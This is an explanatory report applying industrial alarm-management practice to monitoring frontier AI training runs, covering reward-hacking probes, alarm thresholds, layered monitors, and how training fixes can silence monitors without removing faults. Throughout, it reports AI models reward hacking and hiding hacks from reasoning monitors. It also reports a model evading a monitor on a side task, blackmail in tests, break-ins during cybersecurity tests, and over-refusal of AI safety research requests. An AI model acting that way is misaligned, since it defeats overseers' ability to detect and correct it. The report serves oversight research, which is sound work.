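Anthropic has been correspondingly cautious in its later documents. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it only "somewhat unlikely" that training produced unknown pervasive misalignment in the models it covers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the system card still covered both reward hacking in training and evidence from inside the model. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses those sections in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

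### Probes for reward hacking

Probes take less compute than having a second language model read every transcript, because they use activations the monitored model already computes. Goodfire built its reward-hacking probes around a single direction, the difference between average activations on two sets of simple, artificial coding examples. It reports that the probes generalize well beyond those examples and catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss. It proposes using them to pause a run while a hack is in progress, and to find broken or impossible tasks before the model learns to cheat from them.

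Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, across three benchmarks for AI agents. Goodfire defines reward hacking broadly, to include everything from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a memorised solution, and a narrower definition would presumably give lower rates.

Such rates would contaminate any baseline drawn from ordinary training. A top-1% rule would flag only the most extreme cases, and a chart of the average would react only if cheating became still more common. When a known fault is already widespread, a fixed threshold calibrated on labelled examples of honest and dishonest work makes more sense than a limit based on the run's own history.

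Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested a more elaborate probe on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They finetuned one copy of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. For each of the last four layers, they trained an autoencoder on activations from both copies, reduced its features with principal component analysis, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two copies. The classifier gives a probability of hacking at every token. The monitor averages these probabilities over the response and the four layers, and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

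They then ran the monitor on copies it had not been trained on, which were finetuned on mixtures of the two datasets. On all three models, the average probability rose with the share of hacking examples, though it levelled off on Qwen. The table compares the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of alarms that were correct and recall is the share of hacks that the monitor caught.

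| Hacking examples in training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The perfect scores in the first row mean that the monitor and GPT-4o agreed on every answer from the ordinary copies. The other scores are harder to interpret because F1 depends heavily on how common hacking is. If GPT-4o judged 80% of a copy's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

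The training labels are another weakness. The classifier learned to tell which copy had produced an activation, which isn't quite the same as telling whether an answer was a hack. Both copies received identical prompts, so differences between prompts can't explain the result. But the copies' training sets differed in more than honesty, and the classifier may have learned the effects of some other difference. A copy finetuned on honest answers to the reward-hacking prompts would be a better control, for the same reason that Vetter and colleagues used matched advice.

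Wilhelm and colleagues also tracked the signal through each response. On Llama it was high at the start of the written reasoning and then faded, but on Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that read only the first few hundred tokens would therefore work better on Llama than on Qwen. Detecting the signal early in a response does not show how early in training the probe would respond.

The effect of reasoning itself may matter more for a training monitor. Llama and Falcon copies trained on 5% or 10% hacking examples produced a stronger signal when they reasoned in writing before answering than when they answered directly, with the same weights and prompts. The ordinary copies showed no increase. If reinforcement learning led a slightly corrupted model to reason for longer, the monitor's reading could rise even though the model's tendency to cheat had not changed.

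### The situation or the action

A probe that separates honest from dishonest examples may be responding to the circumstances in which models tend to cheat. The texts that most strongly activate Goodfire's direction include a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the direction represents a real concept. It also means a model could activate the direction by reading about cheating, the sort of innocent explanation Anthropic's pipeline had to filter out.

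Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested whether internal readings can identify a harmful action before the model takes it. They tried three methods on three models, all with negative results. They report some results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

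On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, a direction that separated a finetuned version from the original with an AUC of 1.000 failed as a warning. The reading crossed its threshold in none of the 342 cases where researchers wrote the beginning of an unsafe response and the model continued it.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another brought no improvement in five of six combinations.

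The last test used emotion directions in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that had an opportunity to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But in two versions of the story, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the first word that differed, so before that word they couldn't be used to predict which version would end badly. Steering with the emotion directions affected behaviour, but so did steering with directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and the weather, which weakens the case that the emotions were responsible.

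Anthropic found a related ambiguity in Mythos Preview. Features for breaking rules were often active when the model did something it shouldn't. Strengthening them made such actions more likely in some contexts, but in others it made the model more cautious or led it to refuse, apparently by drawing attention to the rule. Activation along directions for positive emotions, which an engineer might not think to monitor, rose before destructive actions and made them more likely.

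These findings are less of a problem for a monitor that uses fixed prompts, because the situation stays constant. The Qwen direction could not predict actions, but it perfectly distinguished the finetuned model from the original, and a training monitor is meant to detect that a model has changed. In live reinforcement learning episodes, the situation keeps changing, so a probe that mostly responds to the situation will mostly track the tasks. Before relying on such a probe, a developer should test it on pairs of episodes with the same task and the same opportunity to cheat, where the model cheated in only one.

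## Alarm limits, alarm load and response

When a probe reading or a T² statistic crosses its limit, someone has to stop other work and find out why. Process engineers have learned from accidents that too many alarms can be as dangerous as too few, and their industry now has detailed rules about what may interrupt an operator and how often.

### What counts as an alarm

An alarm is a notice of a problem that requires a timely response from a person. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), adds that the trigger is generally a measurement passing a defined setting as it approaches an undesirable or unsafe value. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators need enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse.

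A notice that doesn't meet these conditions may still be useful as a logged event. When Altenbernd and colleagues' detector finds a suspicious jump in the weight updates, the program automatically repeats the training step. Nobody needs to respond, so the notice belongs in a log that engineers can search later. A loss curve on a dashboard becomes an alarm only when someone sets a limit on it, writes down what to do if the loss crosses that limit, and names the person who will do it.

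### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. An electrical storm had disrupted the plant about five hours earlier. As operators tried to recover, liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which could not handle it, and a pipe broke.

The control system showed the valve as open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The screens also gave no process overview that would have helped the operators notice that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. HSE's information sheet on alarm handling says the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. These included warnings of the real problem, but nobody could have read, understood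 and acted on each alarm at that speed.

HSE also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. A team under pressure to finish an expensive training run could easily make the same mistake.

### What the standards prescribe

The two main guides to alarm systems are EEMUA 191, which the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2, an American standard from 2009. Honeywell's *Alarm Management Standards* notes that the two guides recommend similar performance measures and the same life cycle for an alarm system, and that the international standard IEC 62682 is based on ISA-18.2. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of EEMUA 191.

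The engineering company ABB summarises EEMUA 191's benchmarks for one operator as less than one alarm per 10 minutes in steady operation, and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, from a maker of control systems, gives typical targets, along with limits beyond which the plant should take action:

| Measure | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
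| Alarms per operator per day | Under 288 | Over 432 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |
| Share of alarms from the 10 most frequent sources | Under 1% to about 5% | Over 20% |
| Chattering or fleeting alarms | 0 | Over 5 |
| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | Under 5 on any day | Over 5 |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Alarms at Milford Haven were arriving at 25 times the threshold of ten in ten minutes.

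These rates don't transfer directly to training, because investigating an alarm there takes a different amount of work. Suppose a run of 350,000 steps lasts 70 days, with a reading every 500 steps, or ten a day. Two hundred separate charts with limits at three standard deviations would produce about five false alarms a day. A plant operator could easily handle five. But if each took a researcher half a day to investigate, they would occupy nearly three people full time. A developer should therefore measure alarm load in hours of review.

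Priority classes help operators decide which alarms to deal with first. According to ABB, EEMUA 191 recommends giving about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. Plants often depart from this split. In an engineering thesis on alarm floods, Hills found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the standard level, which would be 25% to 30%. With that many high-priority alarms, operators can't use the label to choose between them.

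ISA-18.2 also calls for a written justification of every alarm. In this review, known as rationalisation, a team records what could cause the alarm, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how much time there is. The team rejects an alarm if it can't name a useful response. For a training run, the records might look like this:

| Alarm | Possible cause | If nobody responds | Response | Time allowed |
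|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank of recent attention updates is too low | Rounding errors | Loss may rise about 4,000 steps later | Repeat the last stretch at higher precision | 2,000 steps |
| Trait monitor predicts over 6% misaligned answers | Harmful training data | Bad behaviour may spread | Grade the model's answers and inspect recent data | One day |
| Q statistic is too high, with no planned change | Unknown | Unknown | Check each signal, then inspect recent data | Two days |

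The Q alarm fits the standards poorly because a plant engineer sets an alarm's priority by its consequences, and nobody knows the consequences of a previously unseen change. One solution would be to give such alarms low priority at first, then raise the priority if the statistic stays high or a signal with a known meaning also moves.

### Repeating, stale and suppressed alarms

A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly, usually because the signal is hovering near its limit. One such alarm can go off more often than all the others, and Hills found that high-frequency alarms distort the statistics engineers use to judge the whole system. A common remedy is a deadband, which sets a lower limit for clearing the alarm than for raising it and so doesn't delay the first alarm. For example, a T² alarm might start at 11.8 and clear only when the statistic falls below 9.

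Another remedy is to require the signal to stay beyond its limit for two readings in a row. On a Shewhart chart with independent readings, this reduces false alarms from one in 370 readings to about one in 138,000, but it increases the average time to detect a shift of two standard deviations from six readings to 46. The rule therefore suits signals recorded every few seconds better than signals recorded once per checkpoint.

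A stale alarm stays on for so long, often more than a day, that operators stop noticing it. In training, this could happen when a planned change in the data permanently shifts a signal and nobody updates its limit. An engineer should then set a new limit and record why, or withdraw the alarm. An alarm can also stay on because the fault is still there, so its age alone isn't a reason to clear it.

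Operators can temporarily silence, or "shelve", an alarm. Instrumentation Tools' practical guidance page, *Alarm System Management*, warns that shelving and other suppression need controls so that alarms become active again when they are relevant. For a training run, each shelved alarm could have an owner, a reason and an expiry step. An engineer might shelve a gradient-norm alarm for 2,000 steps around a planned drop in the learning rate, while the program keeps recording the signal.

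### How often an alarm is right

Even a monitor with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. The seven-trait monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. About 98% of its alarms were correct, but that figure depends on dangerous checkpoints being common in the test set (217 of 468).

Now suppose that only 1 checkpoint in 200 is dangerous. Among 10,000 checkpoints, 50 are dangerous, and the monitor catches about 49 of them. It also flags about 198 of the 9,950 safe ones, so only 49 of the 247 alarms, or about 20%, are correct. The monitor hasn't changed, but there are far more safe checkpoints for it to flag by mistake.

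The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds of danger after an alarm = odds before × (share of dangerous checkpoints flagged / share of safe checkpoints flagged)

For this monitor, the ratio in brackets is about 49, so an alarm raises the odds that a checkpoint is dangerous from 1:199 to roughly 1:4. If 1 checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous, about 5% of alarms would be correct. If 1 in 200 were dangerous, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.5% of safe checkpoints for half of its alarms to be correct.

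The 20% figure is uncertain because it relies on five false alarms in that test. Even if the checkpoints were independent, the true rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.6%, so between about 10% and 43% of alarms would be correct. The rate might be lower in healthy runs, since none of the five false alarms came in a run that stayed safe. But a frontier run will probably include kinds of harmless training that the test did not, which could raise the rate.

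The absence of an alarm is more informative. If 1 in 200 checkpoints is dangerous, only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged checkpoints would be dangerous, provided the monitor works as well on real faults as on test faults.

### Choosing a limit

Whether an alarm with a 20% chance of being right deserves a review depends on what the review costs and what a missed fault would cost. Call these R and M, and assume that a review always finds a real fault. If p is the probability that a checkpoint is dangerous, a review is worthwhile when

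p × M > R, or p > R/M

If missing a fault is 20 times as bad as doing a review, any checkpoint with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous is worth reviewing. A checkpoint flagged by an alarm that is right 20% of the time is well above that threshold.

The same reasoning can set a control limit. Suppose a signal's healthy readings have a standard deviation of 1, dangerous checkpoints read 3 higher on average with the same scatter, and 50 of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous. The table gives the expected results for four upper limits, with total cost measured in reviews:

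| Limit, in standard deviations | False alarms | Faults missed | Reviews | Total cost if a miss costs 20 reviews | Total cost if a miss costs 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 665 | 3 | 711 | 778 | 1,045 |
| 2 | 226 | 8 | 268 | 427 | 1,062 |
| 2.5 | 62 | 15 | 96 | 405 | 1,639 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 | 38 | 538 | 2,538 |

If one missed fault counts as much as 20 reviews, the best of these limits is 2.5 standard deviations. If it counts as much as 100, the best is 1.5, although 2 is almost as good and needs far fewer reviews. The conventional limit of 3 standard deviations misses half of the faults and is never the best.

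In practice, a shortage of reviewers may determine the limit. A team with time for only 100 reviews can't use a limit below about 2.5, even if it counts a missed fault as equivalent to 100 reviews. If the team had more staff, the table shows that lowering the limit from 2.5 to 2 would take 172 more reviews but catch seven or eight more faults. At 100 reviews per missed fault, the net saving would be equivalent to 577 reviews.

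Reviewers also need spare time, because alarms arrive irregularly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and widely varying review times, if a single reviewer is busy a fraction b of the time, the average wait before a review starts is b/(1 − b) times the average review time. At 80% busy, the wait is four times the average review time, and at 95% it is 19 times. If the average review takes half a day, those waits are 2 days and 9.5 days. The 70-day run completes 47,500 steps in 9.5 days.

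The harm from a miss also depends on when it happens. A lasting fault can still be caught at the next checkpoint, so a miss early in a run may only delay detection, and the average run length measures that delay. A miss at the last checkpoint before release could do much more harm, so a developer might reasonably use tighter limits there.

### A cheap signal, then an expensive test

Developers can reduce the load on reviewers by using a signal that takes little compute to decide when to run a more compute-intensive evaluation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes two such systems, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for detecting misuse of deployed models. Both run a probe first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's probe uses all of the model's layers and covers both the user's input and the model's output, while Google DeepMind's uses one middle layer and covers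 only the input. Both systems show that probes are practical as a first stage, though neither addresses misalignment.

For a training run, the seven-trait monitor could be the first stage, and the graded test of 72 questions the second. Testing only the 247 checkpoints that raised an alarm, instead of all 10,000, would reduce the number of answers to grade from 720,000 to about 18,000. The developer could then ask ten times as many questions at each flagged checkpoint, which would cut the random error near the 6% threshold from about three percentage points to one. That would still require grading only about a quarter as many answers as giving the 72-question test at every checkpoint.

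If the second stage confirmed 90% of the dangerous checkpoints it received and 5% of the safe ones, it would pass on about 44 correct alarms and 10 false ones. People would then review 54 cases instead of 247, and 82% of the alarms would be correct. But the two stages together would miss about 6 of the 50 dangerous checkpoints, whereas the first stage alone missed one. Because a fault has to trigger both stages to reach a person, the first stage should be set to raise alarms easily, and people should check a random sample of the cases that either stage rejects.

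If the second stage of this design tests only behaviour, it will rule out as false any alarms caused by changes that show only in activations, like those in some of Kaplan's finetuned models. A normal result on the behavioural tests should therefore lower an alarm's priority but not close it. If the internal reading stays high at the next few checkpoints, someone should inspect the training data, even if the model's answers still look normal.

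### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with more stages. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, Layer 2 is an investigative agent and Layer 3 is automated investigation, followed by human response. The system is meant to detect misalignment and unauthorised actions by AI agents early enough for responders to intervene before an incident escalates. This is close to HSE's principle that operators need time to respond.

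The system monitors OpenAI's internal use of its models, not its training runs. The company's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists training monitoring as a separate activity.

Figures for an earlier system give an idea of the workload. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that in its first five months, the language model GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of coding agents' actions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which required human review, and none triggered the highest level. People therefore had about seven conversations to review each day, from at most one trajectory in 10,000. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests, so there were fewer unplanned problems than alerts.

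Seven reviews a day is a manageable load for a small team. The monitor's accuracy depends on how many alerts were correct and how many incidents it missed, which can't be determined from the number of reviews. A reader commenting on OpenAI's account, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, asked for a breakdown of incidents by frequency and severity. This would also help other developers estimate base rates for their monitors.

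A training team could use the same order of layers. Signals from every checkpoint would replace the probes, a language model would grade answers from flagged checkpoints, and an agent could then search recent training data for a cause before a person decided what to do. Responders can stop an agent that misbehaves in use, but a bad checkpoint may require them to pause the run and discard several days of training.

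### The danger of silencing a true alarm

Reducing the number of alarms risks removing one that matters. This is a particular concern in AI training, where a serious fault might occur only once and its first sign could look like earlier false alarms. Industrial plants face a similar problem. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* says that meeting EEMUA 191's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that many organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the plant's condition. It recommends considering more than the number of alarms.

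But keeping every alarm is also risky. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes how plants add alarms as they discover new ways to fail, until there are so many in an emergency that they overload operators and cause failures themselves. At Milford Haven, operators missed important warnings that nobody had suppressed.

The usual practice is therefore to fix a nuisance alarm before silencing it, for instance by adding a deadband, correcting the limit or grouping alarms with a common cause. Grouping would have helped with the faulty program that broke 100 of TrainCheck's rules, because engineers had only one bug to investigate. An alarm that is right one time in five isn't a nuisance if missing a real anomaly would be worse than doing five reviews. The right response to a backlog of such alarms is more reviewers or a better second stage.

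When an alarm has to be silenced, a time limit greatly reduces the risk of missing a fault. Suppose that each checkpoint has a 1 in 2,000 chance of starting a fault that only one alarm would catch. Shelving that alarm for 10 checkpoints creates a 0.5% chance of missing such a fault. If someone forgets to restore it and the run continues for 600 checkpoints, the chance is 26%.

Before removing an alarm for good, AI developers can also take a copy of the model, deliberately cause the fault that the alarm is meant to detect, and check whether another alarm goes off in time. This test would be too dangerous in a refinery. If no other alarm goes off in time, they should keep the original, however often it has been wrong.

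## Keeping a monitor informative after its alarms change training

When a trait monitor raises an alarm and someone traces it to bad data, the developer will usually replace the data and carry on. The alarm has done its job, but the absence of further alarms may now be weaker evidence than it was before. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A quiet monitor is evidence of a healthy model because nothing in training pushes the monitor's reading down.
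2. Developers respond to alarms by changing the training.
3. They repeat this until the alarms stop, so they end up keeping models that don't set off the monitor.
4. A change can silence the monitor without removing the fault, so some of those models still have it.

The chart wouldn't show that the monitor had become less sensitive. When 1 checkpoint in 200 is dangerous and the seven-trait monitor misses 1.8% of the dangerous ones, about 1 in 10,000 unflagged checkpoints is dangerous. If repeated fixes raised the miss rate to 50%, about 1 in 400 would be. The monitor would also raise fewer alarms, which would look like progress.

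### When training can act on a signal safely

The argument's first step is too strong as stated. Training constantly pushes the loss down, yet a falling training loss still shows that the model predicts its training text better, because that is what the loss measures. TrainCheck's rule that copies of a weight must match is similar, since engineers can satisfy it only by making the copies match. Errors from a defective chip also don't adapt to the monitor.

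Trait directions, probes and learned features are more vulnerable. Each is a proxy for a disposition, and training might change the proxy without changing the disposition. The risk depends on how directly the monitor feeds into training. If developers include a probe's reading in the training objective, the algorithm computes at every step how to adjust each weight to lower that reading. Fel, Kowal and colleagues found that this can badly degrade the probe. Replacing a dataset after an alarm applies much weaker pressure, perhaps a few dozen times in a run. Accidental exposure is an intermediate case, in which the program that computes rewards gets access to something developers meant to keep for oversight.

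### Two accidents with written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

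If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent and 89 open), there were 126 by the end (46 silent and 80 open). Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only a tenth. Most of the 61% drop therefore probably came from the model using fewer such words, and an engineer who charted those words would have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating much less.

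Google also found that the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is good evidence for the fourth step of the argument, though it comes from one small run and one comparison.

Anthropic had a similar accident. A technical error gave reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward came from a preference model, which is trained to score answers. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

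Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning. In one test, Mythos Preview had to carry out a side task without a monitor detecting it. When its written reasoning was long, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, whereas earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic treats this as a modest but notable increase in the model's control over what it writes. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors.

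Exposure can also pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. According to Anthropic, some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer who checks only the current run for exposure could miss pressure that an older model passed on.

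### What carries over to activations

Accidents like these are less likely to expose activations. Reward code normally works on text, so it would receive a probe's reading only if someone passed it in. That could still happen by mistake, for instance if engineers saved probe scores in the same record that a grading model takes as input.

Training may also change words more easily than internal representations. A model can drop the word "hack" from its reasoning with little effect on its performance, but it may still need to represent a test's weakness to exploit it. Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, a probe could have caught many of the silent hacks in Google's run. However, the probe may not read the same representation that the model needs for cheating, and training directly against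 the probe can separate the two.

Penalising a model's reasoning could make activation monitoring less reliable even if the reward code doesn't use activations. A learned feature that responds to talk of cheating would probably become less active as that talk disappeared, even if the cheating increased. If the feature's reading falls on new episodes but holds steady on saved ones, engineers shouldn't take the fall as evidence that the model is less inclined to cheat.

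### When fixes continue until the alarm stops

The second step needs little testing, because a monitor that never led to a change would be useless. After early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added reinforcement learning tasks that penalise the model for gaining access it shouldn't have, taking destructive shortcuts and going beyond what the user asked. The company says evidence from its monitors also informs training indirectly.

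How much this selects for silent faults depends on how often an attempted repair removes the fault rather than only silencing the alarm. Suppose each attempt to repair a faulty model has a 30% chance of removing the fault, a 10% chance of silencing the alarm while the fault remains, and a 60% chance of changing nothing. The developers keep trying until the alarm stops. Of 100 faulty models, the first attempt fixes 30 and silences the alarm on 10, and the second fixes 18 of the remaining 60 and silences the alarm on 6. In the end, 75 are fixed and 25 have a fault the monitor can no longer detect.

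That 25% depends on how often a fix cures the fault compared with how often it hides the fault, not on the monitor's original miss rate. If only 1% of attempts hid the fault, about 3% of the repaired models would still have it. Understanding the cause before making a change therefore matters more than limiting the number of attempts.

Chance alone can have a similar effect. Developers often run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training, and critics object that a pass means little if developers continue until one passes. With a 1.8% miss rate and independent errors, at least one of 20 faulty snapshots would pass about 30% of the time. Real snapshots resemble each other, so their errors would not be independent, and the true figure could be much lower. But the objection is sound, and a developer who reports a pass should also report how many snapshots failed and what changed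 between them.

A long record of tests without a suspicious result is better evidence that a model has no bad disposition than a single pass at the end of training, provided the developers kept the whole record. A model that was hiding a bad disposition would have had to hide it in every earlier snapshot too, including those from before it could hide it well.

### Separate data for fixing, checking and oversight

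Anthropic tries to fix problems without making its monitors less informative. It compares its method to the usual machine learning split between training, tuning and test data. The test data correspond to what it calls the outer layer of oversight, which consists of monitoring during training, alignment audits and monitoring after deployment. Developers don't train against this layer or use it to compare possible fixes. When it reveals a problem, they build a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates the problem, and try out fixes on that. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the outer layer nor the evaluation.

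Anthropic also looks for the root cause of subtler problems before it acts on them. For example, Claude models were refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Developers showed that certain stylistic features of the requests caused the refusals and traced this to an imbalance between existing training datasets. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Some Claude models had resorted to blackmail in earlier tests, and fixing that took several months. Anthropic has deliberately not tried to change some other behaviours, such as whistleblowing, because it hasn't done the analysis.

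The new tasks for Mythos Preview show how a fix can also reduce the incentive to hide a fault. They reward the model only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the task, so it gains nothing by behaving badly in a less obvious way. In some tasks, the misbehaviour has already happened when the model takes over, and training rewards it for admitting what went wrong and for not making things worse.

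This probably slows selection a great deal, but it doesn't remove it. Developers still try another fix whenever the outer layer raises the alarm again, so over many rounds they keep the models that don't set it off. The method also relies on developers correctly judging whether they have found the root cause, and Anthropic gives no figures for how often a fix silenced a monitor without solving the problem. The separation can also break down by accident, as happened when an error exposed written reasoning in three models.

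Held-out tests may not cover the fault. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic writes that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. That could be a gap in coverage, with no selection involved. The company has since added evaluations aimed at these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Leaving these evaluations out would be hard to justify, but developers will now work to remove the behaviour they measure, so passing them will be weaker evidence about related behaviour.

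Engineers could check whether a monitor still works by testing it again after each major fix. They could finetune a copy of the repaired model on known bad data, as Nghiem and colleagues did to calibrate their monitor, and see whether the alarm still goes off. A modest number of such copies would reveal a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 50%. However, a fault that survived several rounds of fixes may be subtler than one introduced on purpose, so a good result would be only partly reassuring.

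Developers could also keep a second monitor whose results nobody looks at until the decision to release. It should be a different kind of monitor from the first, because a second set of trait directions made from reworded instructions would probably miss most of what the first set misses.

### Faults hidden by a controller

Industrial engineers have a similar problem with automatic control. If a reactor's cooling system slowly clogs, the controller opens the cooling valve further and the temperature stays the same. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure this way until it is too late to control, and recommended that the automatic system also monitor the variables for unusual movements.

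When a controller compensates for a fault, the evidence of the fault moves from the measured variable to the controller's effort. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, demonstrated this on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant by cutting off one of its feeds. They measured how the reactor's pressure, its cooling valve and the composition of a product responded to small changes in a controller's target. The pressure and valve responses each stayed within their normal ranges, but all three responses together clearly distinguished the faulty runs from the healthy ones. The controller's effort therefore belongs on a joint chart with the quantity it controls.

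van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, found the same kind of masking in real machines. They made 247 flights with a small drone whose propellers had 0%, 10% or 15% of the blade missing. At 10% damage the drone followed almost the same path as when it was intact, and at 15% it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions. The researchers measured how closely each reading of rotor speed resembled the one before, because a system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from disturbances. This resemblance was higher in a damaged drone than in an intact one in 59% of comparisons at 10% damage and 76% at 15%.

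So at 10% damage, a single comparison would be little better than chance, and a useful alarm would have to combine many comparisons. The method also needs a healthy reference and doesn't show how close the drone is to losing control. Van Beers and colleagues recommend monitoring signals close to the controller's output, such as rotor speed.

A controller's effort can increase because of an ordinary change in operating conditions as well as a fault. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (Li, Zhao and Huang, 2018) distinguishes the two by what happens afterwards. After an ordinary change, the controller settles at a new position and the readings go back to varying in their usual way. A fault may be too severe for the controller to offset, in which case the unusual movement continues.

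Automatic controllers in a training run can also hide problems from a monitor. With gradient clipping, a chart of the clipped gradient norm can never go above the cap, however unstable the run becomes. The share of steps that needed clipping would show how much the run relied on the cap. Similarly, router entropy can look healthy while depending more and more on the penalty for overusing some experts.

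### A log of every intervention

In the rest of training, developers act as the controller, and the only way to see how much they intervene is to log it. The table gives an invented example in which they respond whenever the honesty reading, measured in standard deviations from its baseline, starts to fall.

| Step | Reason for the change | Corrective examples added | Reading 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
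| 4,000 | Alarm | 2,000 | −0.3 |
| 6,000 | Reading falling, no alarm | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| 8,000 | Reading falling, no alarm | 12,000 | −0.2 |

After the first alarm, the chart looks normal throughout. But the developers need six times as many examples at step 8,000 as at step 4,000, so whatever is lowering the reading is probably getting stronger. Someone should look for the cause before adding a fourth batch.

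Without the log, the same data could be badly misleading. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to analysing process data, gives an example from distillation. Operators can raise the purity of the product by returning more of the condensed liquid to the column. But in the plant's records, more returned liquid goes with lower purity, because operators and controllers return more whenever purity drops. Similarly, an engineer comparing checkpoints might find the worst honesty readings where developers had added the most honesty data, and conclude that the data did harm.

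A useful entry would record the training step, what prompted the change, what the developers changed and by how much, and what they expected to happen. It should also list every monitor they consulted and every fix they tried and abandoned, since those attempts determine how much selection has taken place. The same log should include rollbacks, new limits and shelved alarms. An outside reviewer could then judge how far to trust a chart that shows no alarms.

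Bainbridge observed that plant operators can write down numbers without taking in what they are, so engineers should chart the number of unplanned interventions as well as log them. If a run normally needs four per 10,000 steps and they occur independently, the standard deviation is about two, and a count above ten would be a reason to stop and look for a common cause.

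## Using monitoring evidence in deployment decisions

Charts and intervention logs affect a deployment only if someone has to review them before the model moves to the next stage. Engineers in construction and nuclear power require such reviews at hold points, which are stages that work may not pass until named people have reviewed specified checks. For example, builders may have to wait for an inspector to approve the steel reinforcement before they pour concrete, because nobody can inspect the steel afterwards.

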